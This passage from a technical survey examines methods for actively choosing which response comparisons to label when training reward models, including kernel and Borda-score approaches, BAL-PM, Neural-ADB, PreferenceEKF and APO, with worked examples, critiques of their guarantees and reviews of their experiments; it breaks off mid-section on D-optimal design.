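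### Fitting to binary labels

The formula for v would be exact if labellers reported reward differences with normal noise, but with binary labels there is no closed form. The Laplace approximation finds the most probable reward differences given the labels, then fits a normal distribution with the same curvature at that point. The linear model's H⁻¹ comes from the same approximation. Variational inference searches for the normal distribution closest to the true distribution overall.

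Exact fitting on n labels takes time proportional to n³, because it factorises an n × n matrix. With 10,000 labels, the matrix takes 800 megabytes and one factorisation takes about 3 × 10¹¹ operations, which a modern processor does in seconds. The Laplace approximation repeats this several times. With 100,000 labels, the matrix takes 80 gigabytes and the work grows a thousandfold. Exact fitting is therefore practical at the labelling budgets where active selection matters most, unless the model has to refit after every label.

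Larger datasets need approximations. One method summarises the data with m representative points and takes time proportional to nm². Another method, random Fourier features, replaces the kernel with a fixed list of randomly chosen cosine functions of the embedding. A linear head on those cosines approximates the kernel model, so the linear model's updates and widths apply unchanged.

### Choosing a length scale in thousands of dimensions

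Two random vectors of length 1 in 2,048 dimensions are almost always between 1.37 and 1.46 apart. With s = 0.2, the kernel value between them is about 10⁻¹¹, so a label on one response gives practically no information about any other. With s = 10, the value is 0.99 for every pair. A common starting value for s is the median distance in the pool, which gives a kernel value of 0.61 for a typical pair.

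When distances between embeddings fall in a narrow range, even a good length scale may not help much, because the squared exponential kernel is almost linear in the dot product over that range. The model then behaves like a linear head with some independent variation added to each response. Real embeddings vary mainly along a limited number of directions, and their distances spread out more. A histogram of distances in the pool shows whether the range is narrow. Reducing the embedding to a few dozen dimensions before fitting the kernel model makes curvature easier to learn.

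Another option is to use the labels to fit a separate length scale for each dimension. *Kernelized Offline Contextual Dueling Bandits* (Mehta, Neopane and colleagues, 2023) does this for two-dimensional inputs. A 2,048-dimensional embedding would require fitting 2,048 length scales, as many as a linear head has weights, which would remove much of the reason for using a fixed kernel.

### The Borda score

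That workshop paper introduced a selection algorithm that Mehta, Belakaria and colleagues (2023), in *Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration*, extended to language models. Their algorithm avoids modelling pairs. It replaces the reward with the Borda score, which is the probability that a response beats a random response to the same prompt:

f(x, y) = average over y′ of P(labeller prefers y to y′)

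If there are only three responses, with rewards 2, 1 and 0, their Borda scores are 0.70, 0.50 and 0.30, counting each response as having a 50% chance of beating itself. The response with the highest score, the Borda winner, also has the highest reward.

The second response has to be random so that each label is a noisy measurement of a single response. If the label is 1 when y wins and 0 when it loses, its expected value is f(x, y). Kernel ridge regression can then treat the labels as ordinary numbers and give an estimate and a standard deviation without any approximation for binary labels.

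The algorithm starts with some random comparisons and then repeats four steps:

1. For each prompt and response, calculate an upper and a lower confidence bound on the Borda score.
2. Choose the prompt for which the highest upper bound exceeds the highest lower bound by the most.
3. Take the response with the highest upper bound as the first response.
4. Draw the second response at random, collect the label and refit.

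Suppose the responses to one prompt have score intervals of 0.60–0.80 and 0.00–0.50, and the responses to another have 0.40–0.70 and 0.35–0.75. The best achievable score is uncertain by 0.80 − 0.60 = 0.20 for the first prompt and by 0.75 − 0.40 = 0.35 for the second. The algorithm picks the second prompt and its second response. Choosing the widest interval would instead select the response with 0.00–0.50, which cannot be the best answer to its prompt because the other response scores at least 0.60.

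When labelling ends, the policy gives each prompt the response with the highest lower bound, using the tightest bound from any round.

### What the guarantee covers

Mehta and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ the suboptimality gap is at most a constant times

(L₁/√T) · (B + Φ_T √log(1/δ))

B limits how complicated the reward and the Borda score can be, as measured by the kernel. L₁ converts a gap in Borda score into a gap in reward. Φ_T, the maximum information gain, is the most that T noisy observations could reveal about the function. The guarantee covers the gap on the worst prompt, so it holds whichever prompts users send.

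For a linear kernel, Φ_T grows as d log T and the bound shrinks roughly as d/√T, like the bound Das and colleagues prove for linear rewards. For a squared exponential kernel, Φ_T grows as (log T)^(d+1). The leading term of the bound then increases with every extra label until log T reaches 2(d + 1), which takes about 400 labels when d = 2 and about 10^1780 when d = 2,048. The theory therefore gives no reason to expect a squared exponential kernel to work on raw language model embeddings. It may still work, because people's preferences are probably much simpler than some of the functions the bound covers.

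The constant L₁ can also be very large. Mehta and colleagues state that a suitable L₁ exists for the logistic function, but the logistic curve flattens as reward differences grow, so L₁ is finite only because B bounds the rewards. Suppose two good responses have rewards 2 and 1, and nearly every other response has reward −5. The two good responses then have Borda scores of about 0.9991 and 0.9975, so a reward gap of 1 produces a score gap of about 0.0016, and L₁ has to be at least 640.

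This example also shows why random opponents are uninformative. Telling the two good responses apart by their Borda scores, at two standard errors, takes about 11,000 labels, while comparing them directly takes about 15. In *Active Human Feedback Collection via Neural Contextual Dueling Bandits*, Verma, Lin and colleagues (2025) argue more generally that comparisons between good responses are more useful for finding the best response than comparisons with poor ones.

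The bound also relies on the assumption that the Borda score belongs to the same class of functions as the reward, which need not be true. With a linear kernel, the reward is a weighted sum of the embedding's coordinates, but the Borda score is an average of logistic curves and stays between 0 and 1, so it is generally not such a sum. The assumption therefore rarely holds exactly for the linear kernel.

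Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption is stronger than usual and check it numerically. They drew 1,000 reward functions for each of six combinations of prompt and response dimensions, and compared the estimated complexity of each function with that of its Borda score. The Borda score was simpler in only 16% of cases with no prompt and one-dimensional responses, in 89% with one-dimensional prompts and responses, and in all cases with more dimensions. However, the complexity estimate uses 1,000 points, and any finite set of points gives a finite estimate, so the check could not have detected a Borda score that lies outside the function class.

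The algorithm did well in the one setting that resembles the theory, where prompts and responses were single numbers and the reward was one of ten random smooth functions. Each method started with 25 random comparisons and selected more until it had 500. The full algorithm had smaller median and worst-case gaps than random sampling. It also beat a version that chose the first response in the same way but drew the prompts at random, so choosing the prompt helped, at least in two dimensions.

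### What replaced the kernel for language models

Mehta and colleagues do not use the kernel model in their language model experiments. A random string of tokens would lose to almost any real answer, so they draw the second response from the model before preference training. They also train the policy with DPO, in which the policy's log-probabilities, relative to those of the starting model, serve as a reward.

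The uncertainty estimate comes from dropout, which switches off a random 5% of the units in one layer. Repeating the calculation with different units switched off gives a spread of log-probabilities for each token, and the confidence bounds extend four standard deviations either side of the mean. At each step the method scores 96 prompts and selects the top 32 for labelling. The theorem does not cover the dropout-based bounds or this selection procedure.

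To check dropout, they measured the spread on 20,560 questions from the quiz show Jeopardy!. The spread was largest for wrong answers, as it should be if it reflects the model's knowledge, and they conclude that the estimates are "somewhat meaningful". In initial tests, a more elaborate method with additional network layers worked about as well but used more memory.

The main experiments compared active selection with uniform sampling in eight combinations of model and dataset. The models were GPT-2, Pythia-2.8B and Llama-3-8B, and the datasets covered assistant conversations, Reddit posts, haikus and Jeopardy! questions. GPT-4o-mini supplied the training labels, and GPT-4o judged the trained policies against the starting model. Mehta and colleagues report that active selection consistently outperformed uniform sampling, especially later in training, with gains of over 13%. They also describe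 the results as noisy, with high standard errors, because their budget allowed few repeated runs. On Jeopardy!, the win rate hardly improved with either method, but the actively trained models more often declined to answer when they would have been wrong.

These results are modest evidence for choosing prompts by how uncertain their best achievable score is, but not for using kernels or the version of the Borda algorithm that was analysed. No person labelled any of the comparisons.

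### Covering the embedding space

Small neural networks can also fit nonlinear reward functions on stored embeddings. *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (Melo, Tigas et al., 2024) trains several, each with a few million weights, on features from a frozen language model. It measures uncertainty as the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions, which distinguishes a lack of knowledge from a real tie between the responses. If two networks give the first response a 90% and a 10% chance of winning, the average is 50% and the uncertainty is 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368. If both predict 50%, the uncertainty is 0.693 − 0.693 = 0.

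Used alone, this rule, BALD (Bayesian active learning by disagreement), did no better than random sampling on the TL;DR summary dataset. Melo and colleagues attribute this partly to redundancy. Similar comparisons have similar uncertainty, so the top of the ranking contains many near-copies, and labelling one of them would have made the rest less useful. Only about 70% of the prompts in a BALD batch were distinct.

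Their method, BAL-PM, adds a score for how well the chosen prompts cover the embedding space:

score = uncertainty + β · [log D(x) − ψ(n(x) + 1)/d]

D(x) is twice the distance from prompt x to its k-th nearest neighbour among all the prompts, labelled or not, so it is large in sparse regions. n(x) is the number of labelled prompts within that neighbourhood, and ψ is the digamma function, which grows roughly like a logarithm. After each pick the method updates n(x) but not the uncertainties, so filling a batch requires no retraining. Dividing by the dimension d makes the effect of n(x) small. With d = 2,048, the first labelled neighbour lowers the bracket by only 0.0005, so β has to be large for n(x) to matter. A large β also favours isolated prompts, which Melo and colleagues warn could include nonsense.

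The BAL-PM paper tested the method on existing human labels, selecting from 92,858 TL;DR comparisons and running each method five times. BAL-PM needed 33% fewer labels than random sampling to reach the same test log-likelihood. On summaries of news articles, which were absent from the training data, it needed 68% fewer. The savings on TL;DR were 31–33% when language models with 70 and 140 billion parameters replaced the 7-billion-parameter one. These results are stronger evidence than the experiments with simulated labellers because they use human labels, but the paper evaluates only the reward model, not a policy trained on it.

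The size of the saving may depend on the pool. The pool contained only about 14,000 distinct prompts, with nearly seven comparisons per prompt, so random sampling often repeated prompts. A pool with one comparison per prompt would have less redundancy to remove. Random sampling restricted to unused prompts, which requires no uncertainty estimate, would show how much of the 33% saving comes from avoiding repeats.

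### Neural dueling bandits

In a dueling bandit problem, an algorithm repeatedly picks two options and learns only which one won. Verma and colleagues treat preference collection as this kind of problem. Their algorithm, Neural-ADB, trains a neural network to predict rewards and measures uncertainty with a linear model whose features are the network's gradients at its initial weights. According to theory, training changes the weights of a very wide network so little that the linear model approximates the network well.

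The algorithm picks the prompt with the most uncertain comparison, as APO does. The first response is the one with the highest predicted reward. The second is the one with the highest sum of predicted reward and uncertainty relative to the first, so it is usually either a strong alternative or one whose reward is uncertain. A variant draws a random score for each response from the predicted distribution and picks the response with the highest score. Both versions avoid using labels on comparisons with poor responses, which the Borda method needs.

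Verma and colleagues claim that the suboptimality gap shrinks as √(d̃/T), where d̃ measures the effective number of dimensions in the comparisons. The proof as written does not establish this, because it needs a lower bound on how much the average label reveals about every direction but uses an upper bound. If every labelled comparison had z = (1, 0), for example, the width along (0, 1) would never shrink. The theorem also requires a network with more weights than there are labels, so some directions of the gradient space always remain unmeasured.

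The experiments use synthetic reward functions of 20-dimensional random vectors, such as the square 10(xᵀθ)², with ten responses per prompt. Over ten runs, Neural-ADB had a smaller worst-case gap than random sampling, the Borda algorithm and APO on most functions. The square function is an extreme test for a linear model because its inputs are symmetric around zero. Increasing xᵀθ therefore raises the reward as often as it lowers it, and the best linear weight is zero. The results confirm that a neural network is better when the reward is strongly curved, but they don't show how curved human preferences are in a language model's embedding space.

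### Tracking uncertainty in a subspace of the weights

An ensemble has to train several networks, and a full covariance matrix over the weights of even one network is large. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, restrict the weights to a small subspace:

θ = θ₀ + Au

Training on a small initial set of labels gives the starting weights θ₀. The matrix A holds the main directions in which the weights moved during that training, and stays fixed afterwards. Only u, a vector of 200 numbers, changes as new labels arrive. Their networks have two hidden layers of 64 units, with 4,096 weights between those layers alone. A covariance matrix for these weights would have over 16 million entries, while the one for u has 40,000.

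PreferenceEKF updates u with an extended Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking a moving object from noisy measurements. For each new label, it approximates the network as linear around the current weights, then adjusts the mean and covariance of u. This is nearly the same as the one-pass update for a linear head, with the difference between the two responses' gradients in place of z. It also differs in assuming a noise variance of 0.07 for every label. Labels on close comparisons have a variance of about 0.25, so the filter underestimates their variance by a factor of more than three.

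To choose a comparison, the method draws 100 networks from the distribution of u and picks the comparison with the highest information gain, the same quantity BALD uses. The main tests used 60 simulated labels on each of 12 control tasks, with 12 runs per task. PreferenceEKF predicted held-out preferences as well as or better than four alternatives, including ensembles and dropout, and trained about five times faster than an ensemble. It was also well calibrated, although Zhou and Biyik measured calibration on only one task with three runs.

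The version with random sampling also matched or beat the other methods, so part of the advantage comes from fitting the network better rather than choosing better comparisons. Information gain was the only selection rule that did at least as well as random sampling with all five methods. The disagreement rule, which Christiano and colleagues used in 2017, did worse than random sampling with at least one. Policies trained on the five methods' reward models performed about equally well, so the more accurate predictions did not produce better behaviour. In a separate test on labels from crowdworkers, none of the methods predicted preferences well, which Zhou and Biyik attribute to differences between the workers.

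They did not test language models, and they say it is unclear whether the approach would work for reward models of that size. A small network on frozen embeddings is an easier case. For tasks with camera images, they trained the network on embeddings from a pretrained image model and report promising results. The same setup would work with text embeddings.

### Kernel against linear on language model embeddings

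None of these papers directly compares a kernel model with a linear head on language model embeddings. Mehta and colleagues use kernels only on synthetic inputs, and Melo and colleagues use neural networks throughout. The case for using a kernel on text embeddings is the general argument that preferences can be nonlinear, but the argument about distances in high dimensions suggests that the benefit could be small.

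A labelling team can find out within minutes which model best predicts its own data by adding a Gaussian process to the earlier test of a linear head against a small network and comparing log-loss on held-out comparisons. A sensible kernel is the sum of a linear and a squared exponential kernel, each with its own scale. The reward is then a linear function of the embedding plus a nonlinear correction, which the fit can shrink towards zero if the labels do not support it.

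A lower log-loss would justify using the kernel as the reward model, but not necessarily using it to select comparisons. Melo and colleagues used a reward model flexible enough to fit nonlinear preferences, yet selecting with BALD did no better than random sampling on TL;DR until they added the coverage term.

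## The APO algorithm, which asks about the most uncertain comparison

With a linear head, a selection rule needs no separate coverage term, because the confidence width is already largest in directions that few labelled comparisons cover. Active Preference Optimization (APO), which Das and colleagues presented at ECML PKDD in 2025, therefore selects comparisons by width alone. They prove a guarantee for a version that picks one comparison at a time, but their experiments use one that picks batches.

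### One comparison at a time

APO assumes the Bradley–Terry model and a linear reward on fixed embeddings. Each prompt comes with a set of possible responses. The algorithm starts with θ̂ = 0 and H = λI, then repeats four steps until the budget T runs out:

1. For each prompt, calculate the confidence width of every pair of responses and keep the widest pair.
2. Send the widest of all those pairs to a labeller.
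3. Refit θ̂ to the labels collected so far, allowing only weight vectors of length at most S.
4. Recalculate H with the new θ̂.

After the last round, APO averages the heads from all T rounds. Its greedy policy then chooses, for each prompt, the response with the highest reward under the averaged head.

Suppose H = diag(2, 1), as in the earlier example with four labels on (1, 0). One prompt has two responses whose embeddings differ by (1, 0), which gives a width of 0.71. Another prompt has three responses with embeddings (0, 0), (0, 0.8) and (0.3, 0). The width is 0.80 for the first and second responses, 0.21 for the first and third, and 0.83 for the second and third. APO selects the pair with the largest width, the second and third responses. Their difference vector is shorter than (1, 0), but it points mostly along the second coordinate, where there are no labels yet.

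The width doesn't depend on which responses are good, so APO selects two poor responses for labeling as readily as two good ones. Yet Das and colleagues point out that a policy can be good without an accurate reward model, since it only has to find the best response to each prompt.

The width also doesn't depend on how predictable the answer is. If the head gives one response a 99.9% chance of winning, the label adds only 0.001·zzᵀ to H, so the width barely falls and APO may select the same comparison again. Rules that favour near-ties avoid this repetition.

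The last step averages the heads for the sake of the proof. Refitting θ̂ can make widths rise again, so the proof bounds their average over the rounds rather than their final values. The average includes the earliest fits, starting with θ̂ = 0, so the final head is probably better in practice.

### A list of queries that needs no answers

The version in the experiments starts from a fixed list of comparisons, each a prompt with two responses. It calculates the width of each comparison, sends the B widest to be labelled, updates the head with a gradient-based optimiser, and repeats. It uses the last head instead of the average. It trains the language model with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and the usual KL penalty, instead of using the greedy policy.

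Its most important change is replacing H with the unweighted matrix V described earlier. V depends only on the embeddings of the comparisons already chosen, so a team with a fixed pool can compute the whole list of queries before labeling begins.

For example, with λ = 1, the comparisons z_A = (1, 0), z_B = (0, 0.9) and z_C = (0.6, 0.6) have widths 1, 0.9 and 0.85, so APO asks about A first. V then becomes diag(2, 1) and the widths become 0.71, 0.9 and 0.73, so APO asks about B next. After that, the widths are 0.71, 0.67 and 0.62, and the next pick is A again, or C if the team wants only one label per comparison. This order does not depend on the labellers' answers.

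This makes the method much easier to use with a commercial vendor, because all the comparisons can be sent out at once and slow labellers do not delay the selection. The method also satisfies one condition of the confidence-interval theorem that Zhao and Jun use, since the labels play no part in choosing the comparisons. However, the theorem still requires an enormous number of labels.

The disadvantage is that the selection does not depend on the answers. If the first 1,000 labels showed that people always prefer polite responses, the list would still contain the same comparisons of polite and rude responses. Das and colleagues describe the selection as adaptive, but with V it adapts only to the embeddings.

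The paper gives computing time and memory as the reason for using V. V does save time, but only a little for a linear head. With 2,048 dimensions, 10,000 labels and a pool of 10,000 comparisons, rebuilding H and recalculating every width after each label takes roughly 7 × 10¹⁴ multiplications, which a graphics processor can do in under an hour. H and V take the same amount of memory. A team that can wait for labels between batches could therefore keep H.

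The batch version of APO updates V only between batches, so one batch can contain many near-copies of the same comparison. An exact comparison can't appear twice in the same batch, but a later batch can select it again. Repeating a comparison is useful when a second person judges it, but in an existing dataset with one label per comparison, the repeat only gives the same label.

The list also depends on the pool staying fixed. When Lin and colleagues used APO as a baseline on summaries and long answers to questions, they followed the original algorithm and did not generate new responses as the language model changed.

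### A pool on which random sampling fails

Das and colleagues prove that random sampling can leave a suboptimality gap that does not shrink while there are far fewer labels than prompts. Their proof uses a two-dimensional pool in which every prompt has two responses, a and a′, and a is always better. Most prompts share one difference vector, z_g, and a few share another, z_b. The angle between z_g and z_b is more than 90°, and the true weights θ* point halfway between them.

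Suppose 1,000 ordinary prompts have z_g = (0.87, 0.5), one odd prompt has z_b = (−0.87, 0.5), and θ* = (0, 13.8). If the first coordinate represents length and the second correctness, labellers care only about correctness. The correct response is the longer one at the ordinary prompts and the shorter one at the odd prompt. The reward of a is 6.9 higher than that of a′ at every prompt, so labellers prefer a about 99.9% of the time.

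If we draw 50 prompts at random and label them, the chance of drawing the odd prompt is at most 50/1,001, or 5%. The chance that a labeller picks the worse response on at least one prompt is also at most about 5%. So with probability at least 0.90, all 50 prompts are ordinary and the labeller preferred a on every one.

The log-loss on these data depends only on z_gᵀθ, and it falls as z_gᵀθ rises. Among weight vectors of length at most 13.8, the best fit therefore points along z_g:

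θ̂ = 13.8 · z_g = (12.0, 6.9)

At the odd prompt this head predicts a reward difference of

z_bᵀθ̂ = 13.8 × (−0.5) = −6.9

The policy picks the long, wrong answer there and loses 6.9. Penalizing large weights does not help, because the fitted head then points along z_g whenever most of the labels favour a, so the failure probability is about 0.95.

APO finds the odd prompt within its first two picks. At the start every comparison has the same width, so the first pick is arbitrary and probably an ordinary prompt. With λ = 1, that label reduces the width at the ordinary prompts from 1 to 0.90, but at the odd prompt only to 0.98, so APO picks the odd prompt next. If both labels favour a, which happens 99.8% of the time, the refitted head ranks the responses correctly at all 1,001 prompts. Random sampling without repeats would need 901 labels for a 90% chance of including the odd prompt. The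 batch version loses this advantage if it picks all 50 comparisons at once, because all the widths are tied when it chooses.

The size of the failure depends on how one measures the gap. Das and colleagues use the loss at the worst prompt, which is 6.9. The average loss over the 1,001 prompts is about 0.007.

This holds more generally for groups that random sampling misses. If a fraction f of the prompts resembles the odd prompt, 50 random draws miss all of them with probability (1 − f)^50, and the average loss is then 6.9f. The expected loss from missing the group is at most 0.05, when f is about 2%, because a smaller group contributes little to the average and random sampling rarely misses a much larger one. With more labels, this maximum falls roughly as 1/T.

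The counterexample is therefore a good reason to select comparisons actively when mistakes on rare prompts are harmful, as they might be for a medical question that few users ask. It gives much less reason to expect active selection to improve the average quality of responses, which most experiments measure.

### The lower bound for any method

Das and colleagues also prove that for any method of choosing comparisons, there is a reward function on which the expected gap is at least a constant times d/√T, where d is the number of dimensions.

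The proof uses only one prompt. Each possible response is embedded as a different corner of a d-dimensional cube, with every coordinate equal to −½ or ½. Each true weight is either 1/√T or −1/√T. The best response has the same sign as the weight in every coordinate, and each wrong sign lowers the reward by 1/√T.

The weights are too small for their signs to be determined reliably from T labels. If two responses differ in some coordinate, flipping the sign of its weight changes their reward difference by 2/√T. The logistic function has a slope of at most ¼, so the win probability changes by at most 1/(2√T). The standard error of a win rate estimated from T near-even comparisons is also 1/(2√T). So even if all T labels are informative about this coordinate, the win probabilities under the two signs differ by only about one standard error.

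Das and colleagues make this precise with an inequality that limits how well any test can tell two similar distributions apart. Averaged over the possible weight vectors, a method gets each sign wrong with probability at least 15%. With d coordinates at 1/√T each, the expected gap for some weight vector is at least 0.15·d/√T. (Their own proof counts 2/√T per wrong sign, which doubles the constant but does not affect the rate.)

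The weights of the hard reward function shrink as the budget T grows, so the bound does not mean that the gap in any one project falls as 1/√T. If the reward function is fixed and the set of prompts and responses is finite, enough well-spread labels will eventually identify the best response to every prompt, which makes the gap zero.

The lower bound also applies to random sampling, and APO has only a small advantage in the bound's hard case. Two random corners differ in half of their coordinates on average, so random sampling requires about twice as many labels as choosing the most informative pairs for the same precision. APO's large advantage in the previous example came from the uneven pool.

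### The upper bound for APO

For the version that picks one comparison at a time, the gap is at most of order d√(κ/T) with high probability, ignoring logarithmic factors and a factor of S^(3/2). The number κ measures how uninformative a label can be when one response is much better than the other.

The proof starts with an arbitrary prompt. Let z be the embedding of its best response minus that of the response the policy picks, so that the loss is zᵀθ*. The policy picked the response with the highest reward under the averaged head θ̄, so zᵀθ̄ cannot be positive. Subtracting it can only increase the expression:

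loss ≤ zᵀ(θ* − θ̄) = average over rounds t of zᵀ(θ* − θ̂_t)

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, each term is at most the product of the width of z in that round and the distance between θ* and θ̂_t. As described earlier, Das and colleagues bound this distance by roughly S^(3/2)·√d.

APO picked the widest comparison in every round, so z was no wider than the comparison sent to the labeller. The bound therefore doesn't depend on the prompt and holds even for the worst one. Random sampling doesn't guarantee this, because the comparison at an unusual prompt can be wider than any in the labelled data.

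It remains to show that the labelled comparisons had small widths on average. Each label enters H with a weight σ̇ of at least 1/κ, so a width measured with H is at most √κ times the width measured with an unweighted matrix V, which has κλI in place of λI. Adding a comparison with width v under V multiplies the determinant of V by 1 + v². T vectors of limited length can increase the determinant by a factor of at most about (1 + T/(λκd))^d. The squared widths therefore sum to at most about 2d·log(1 + T/(λκd)), and the average width is of order √(d/T).

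Multiplying √d for the distance, √κ for the change of matrix and √(d/T) for the average width gives d√(κ/T).

The same argument helps justify using V to select comparisons. Under V, the largest width in the pool never increases as labels accumulate, so its final value is no larger than its average, and the last head can replace θ̄. The argument requires fitting the head exactly and updating V after every comparison, so it does not apply to the batches used in the experiments.

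### Why κ can make the bound useless

κ is the largest value of 1/σ̇(zᵀθ) over all the comparisons and all weight vectors of length at most S. If rewards can differ by at most 2, κ is 9.5. For a limit of 4 it is 57, and for 6.9 it is about 1,000. Beyond that it grows roughly as e^u, where u is the limit.

Large reward differences make labels uninformative because labellers nearly always give the same answer. In the earlier example, reducing the width along (1, 0) to 0.1 takes 396 labels when the model predicts 50%, but about 99,000 when it predicts 99.9%.

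For the pool on which random sampling fails, S must be at least 13.8, the length of θ*. A weight vector of that length pointing along z_g gives a reward difference of 13.8, so κ is about e^13.8, or one million. The true reward differences are only 6.9, but the definition of κ covers every weight vector that the fit allows.

With d = 2, T = 50 and κ = 1,000,000, the upper bound is of order

d√(κ/T) = 2 × √20,000 = 283

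No policy can lose more than 6.9 on this pool, so the bound gives no information. Even without constants and logarithms, d√(κ/T) falls below 6.9 only after about 84,000 labels, and the S^(3/2) factor makes the bound another 51 times larger. (The theorem also requires the weights to sum to zero, which can be arranged by placing the same pool in three dimensions, without changing κ.) The direct calculation shows that APO does well on this pool, but the theorem does not prove it.

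In a milder version of the pool, with θ* = (0, 2), κ is only 9.5. The better response has a reward only 1 higher, and labellers choose it 73% of the time. Random sampling with a penalised fit still fails about 95% of the time. With 50 labels, d√(κ/T) is now 0.87, just below the largest possible loss of 1, but the factor S^(3/2) raises it to 2.5.

Das and colleagues believe the √κ factor is unavoidable because they measure the gap in rewards rather than win probabilities, and they conjecture a lower bound of d√(κ/T). If they are right, APO's bound has the best possible dependence on κ too. They note that the bound of Mehta and colleagues grows in proportion to κ.

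### Thousands of dimensions

Even without κ, the bounds are large for language model embeddings. With d = 2,048 and 10,000 labels, d/√T is about 20. It falls to 1 at about 4.2 million labels and to 0.1 at about 420 million. With S = 1 and embeddings of length at most 1, two rewards can differ by at most 2, so the upper bound is uninformative with fewer than a million labels.

The lower bound is less discouraging for pools whose responses differ in only a few directions, because its hard case spreads the reward evenly over all d coordinates and requires responses that differ in every one of them. If a pool's difference vectors lay in a 50-dimensional subspace, d would be 50 instead of 2,048, and d/√T would be 0.5 at 10,000 labels. It is therefore worth checking how many dimensions the difference vectors span before relying on either bound.

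The theorems are still useful for explaining why the selection rule covers every direction. They can't tell a team how many labels to buy.

### Other preference models and DPO

APO-Gen extends the method to preferences that do not come from rewards. It assumes that the true preference function belongs to a given class of functions f(x, y, y′), each giving the probability that y beats y′ for prompt x.

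After each label, APO-Gen finds the function that best fits the labels so far and keeps every function that fits nearly as well. The uncertainty of a comparison is the largest disagreement about it between any two of these functions. The algorithm drops a response once another beats it by a margin larger than the uncertainty of their comparison, then asks about the most uncertain comparison among the remaining responses. At the end, the policy picks at random from the remaining responses to each prompt. Unlike APO, APO-Gen stops collecting labels on responses that are clearly poor.

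Without rewards, the best response needs another definition. Das and colleagues use the Condorcet winner, which is the response that wins at least half the time against every other response. A prompt may have no Condorcet winner, for example if A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A, so APO-Gen has to assume that every prompt has one.

The APO paper also calls the Condorcet winner a stronger competitor than the Borda winner used by Mehta and colleagues, and incorrectly states that a Condorcet winner is always a Borda winner. If A beats both B and C 51% of the time and B always beats C, A is the Condorcet winner, but B has the higher Borda score, 0.66 against 0.51. Under the Bradley–Terry model, both winners are the response with the highest reward, so the choice between them makes no difference to APO.

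The bound for APO-Gen is of order √(d_E·log(NT)/T). N measures how many different functions the class contains at a given precision. The Eluder dimension, d_E, is roughly the length of the longest sequence of comparisons in which the earlier answers never determine the next one. For a linear reward, the bound becomes κd/√T, a factor of √κ worse than APO's. On the two-dimensional pool it comes to about 283,000, although the gap it bounds is now a difference in win probability and cannot exceed 0.5. The experiments do not include APO-Gen, and searching a class of neural networks for the two that disagree most would be difficult.

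The extension to DPO is simpler. If the policy's log-probabilities are linear in θ apart from a normalising constant, that constant cancels in a comparison of two responses to the same prompt. This leaves zᵀθ plus a known offset from the starting model, so APO can calculate the widths as before. Fine-tuning a whole language model does not satisfy this linearity assumption.

### The movie review experiment

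Das and colleagues first tested the batch version on completions of movie reviews from the IMDb dataset. They created 10,000 comparisons, 8,000 for training and 2,000 for testing, and used a sentiment classifier to label the more positive completion in each as preferred. The encoder was the fine-tuned GPT-2 described earlier.

APO's reward model was more accurate with 5% of the data than the one trained on a random 40%. If these are shares of the training set, 400 selected comparisons beat 3,200 random ones. This 87.5% reduction in data is much larger than the 33% that Melo and colleagues found on human labels.

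Two features of the experiment may have enlarged APO's advantage over random sampling. The classifier labels comparisons consistently, so there is no label noise for repeated or close comparisons to average out. The encoder had also been trained on the preferred completions from all 8,000 comparisons, though random sampling used the same encoder.

The fitting method could also favour APO. When V = λI, the width is proportional to the length of z, so APO's first batch contains the comparisons with the longest difference vectors. Longer vectors produce larger gradients, so the head moves further on each step. If the optimiser stopped before reaching the minimum, some of APO's advantage could come from faster fitting rather than better comparisons. Fitting both heads exactly would settle this and takes only seconds with frozen embeddings. A baseline that always picks the longest difference vectors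 would show how much V contributes.

They then trained policies with PPO. For APO, they used a reward model fitted to 10% of the data, and for random sampling, they used the most accurate one, which was fitted to 40%. They used the sentiment classifier to measure how often each policy's output beat the starting model's. They also tested Mehta and colleagues' AE-DPO and APL, which selects prompts for which the model's output is uncertain and response pairs that the model ranks with high confidence.

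| Method | Win rate against the starting model |
| --- | --- |
| APO | 72% |
| AE-DPO | 62% |
| APL | 56% |
| Random sampling | 54% |

The comparison between APO and random sampling is the most informative because both used PPO. AE-DPO and APL train the policy with DPO, so their lower win rates may reflect the training method as well as the choice of comparisons. The paper gives each win rate as a single number, so it is hard to judge how much the rates would vary between training runs.

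The 54% for random sampling is surprisingly low, given that positive sentiment is easy to learn and this policy's reward model was trained on thousands of consistent labels. Part of APO's lead may therefore come from a weak baseline.

### The dialogue experiment

The other experiment used the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2b and single-turn conversations from Anthropic-HH. Das and colleagues scored the chosen and rejected responses with an existing reward model based on Mistral-7b, then built a training pool of 8,000 comparisons from three groups:

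| Reward of chosen response minus rejected response | Comparisons in the pool | Share of the pool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −1 to 1 | 4,500 | 56% |
| 1 to 3 | 2,500 | 31% |
| Over 3 | 1,000 | 13% |

Das and colleagues deliberately weighted the pool towards close pairs. Before this weighting, close pairs made up about 43% of the pool, with about 7,500 comparisons against 6,500 and 3,300 in the other two groups. Das and colleagues explain that random sampling is more likely to hurt performance in a pool weighted this way, which makes careful selection more important. The experiment therefore shows how APO performs when many comparisons are of little use, and the gain would probably be smaller on an ordinary pool.

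The grouping also removed comparisons with a difference below −1, where the reward model strongly disagreed with the recorded choice. Some of these would have been labelling mistakes. A real pool contains such comparisons, and a rule that uses only widths cannot screen them out.

With up to 4,000 labels, APO's reward model was always more accurate on 2,000 test comparisons than the one trained with random sampling, whether there were 5 or 20 rounds of selection. Accuracy was higher with 20 rounds for the same number of labels. With more rounds, APO updates both V and the head more often. More frequent updates to V should reduce redundancy, but the experiment does not separate their effect from that of updating the head.

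After PPO, the policy trained with APO's reward model beat the starting model 55% of the time, compared with 40% for random sampling. The Mistral reward model was the judge, although it had also been used to build the training pool. By its scores, APO improved only slightly on the starting model and random sampling made it worse, so APO's 15-point lead is weaker evidence than the same lead over a baseline that had improved on the starting model.

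## Other rules for choosing comparisons, singly and in batches

APO selects the comparison with the widest confidence interval, even if the winner is already clear. Other rules also take the predicted winner into account. Among these, D-optimal design is meant to estimate the linear head's weights accurately, while uncertainty sampling and a rule by Zhao and Jun are meant only to predict the winner correctly.

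### D-optimal design

D-optimal design chooses the comparisons that maximize the determinant of the information matrix H. The heads that remain plausible after labelling form an ellipsoid around the fitted head, and its volume is proportional to 1/√det(H), so a larger determinant leaves fewer plausible heads.

If the model gives the first response a probability p of winning, one more label changes the determinant to

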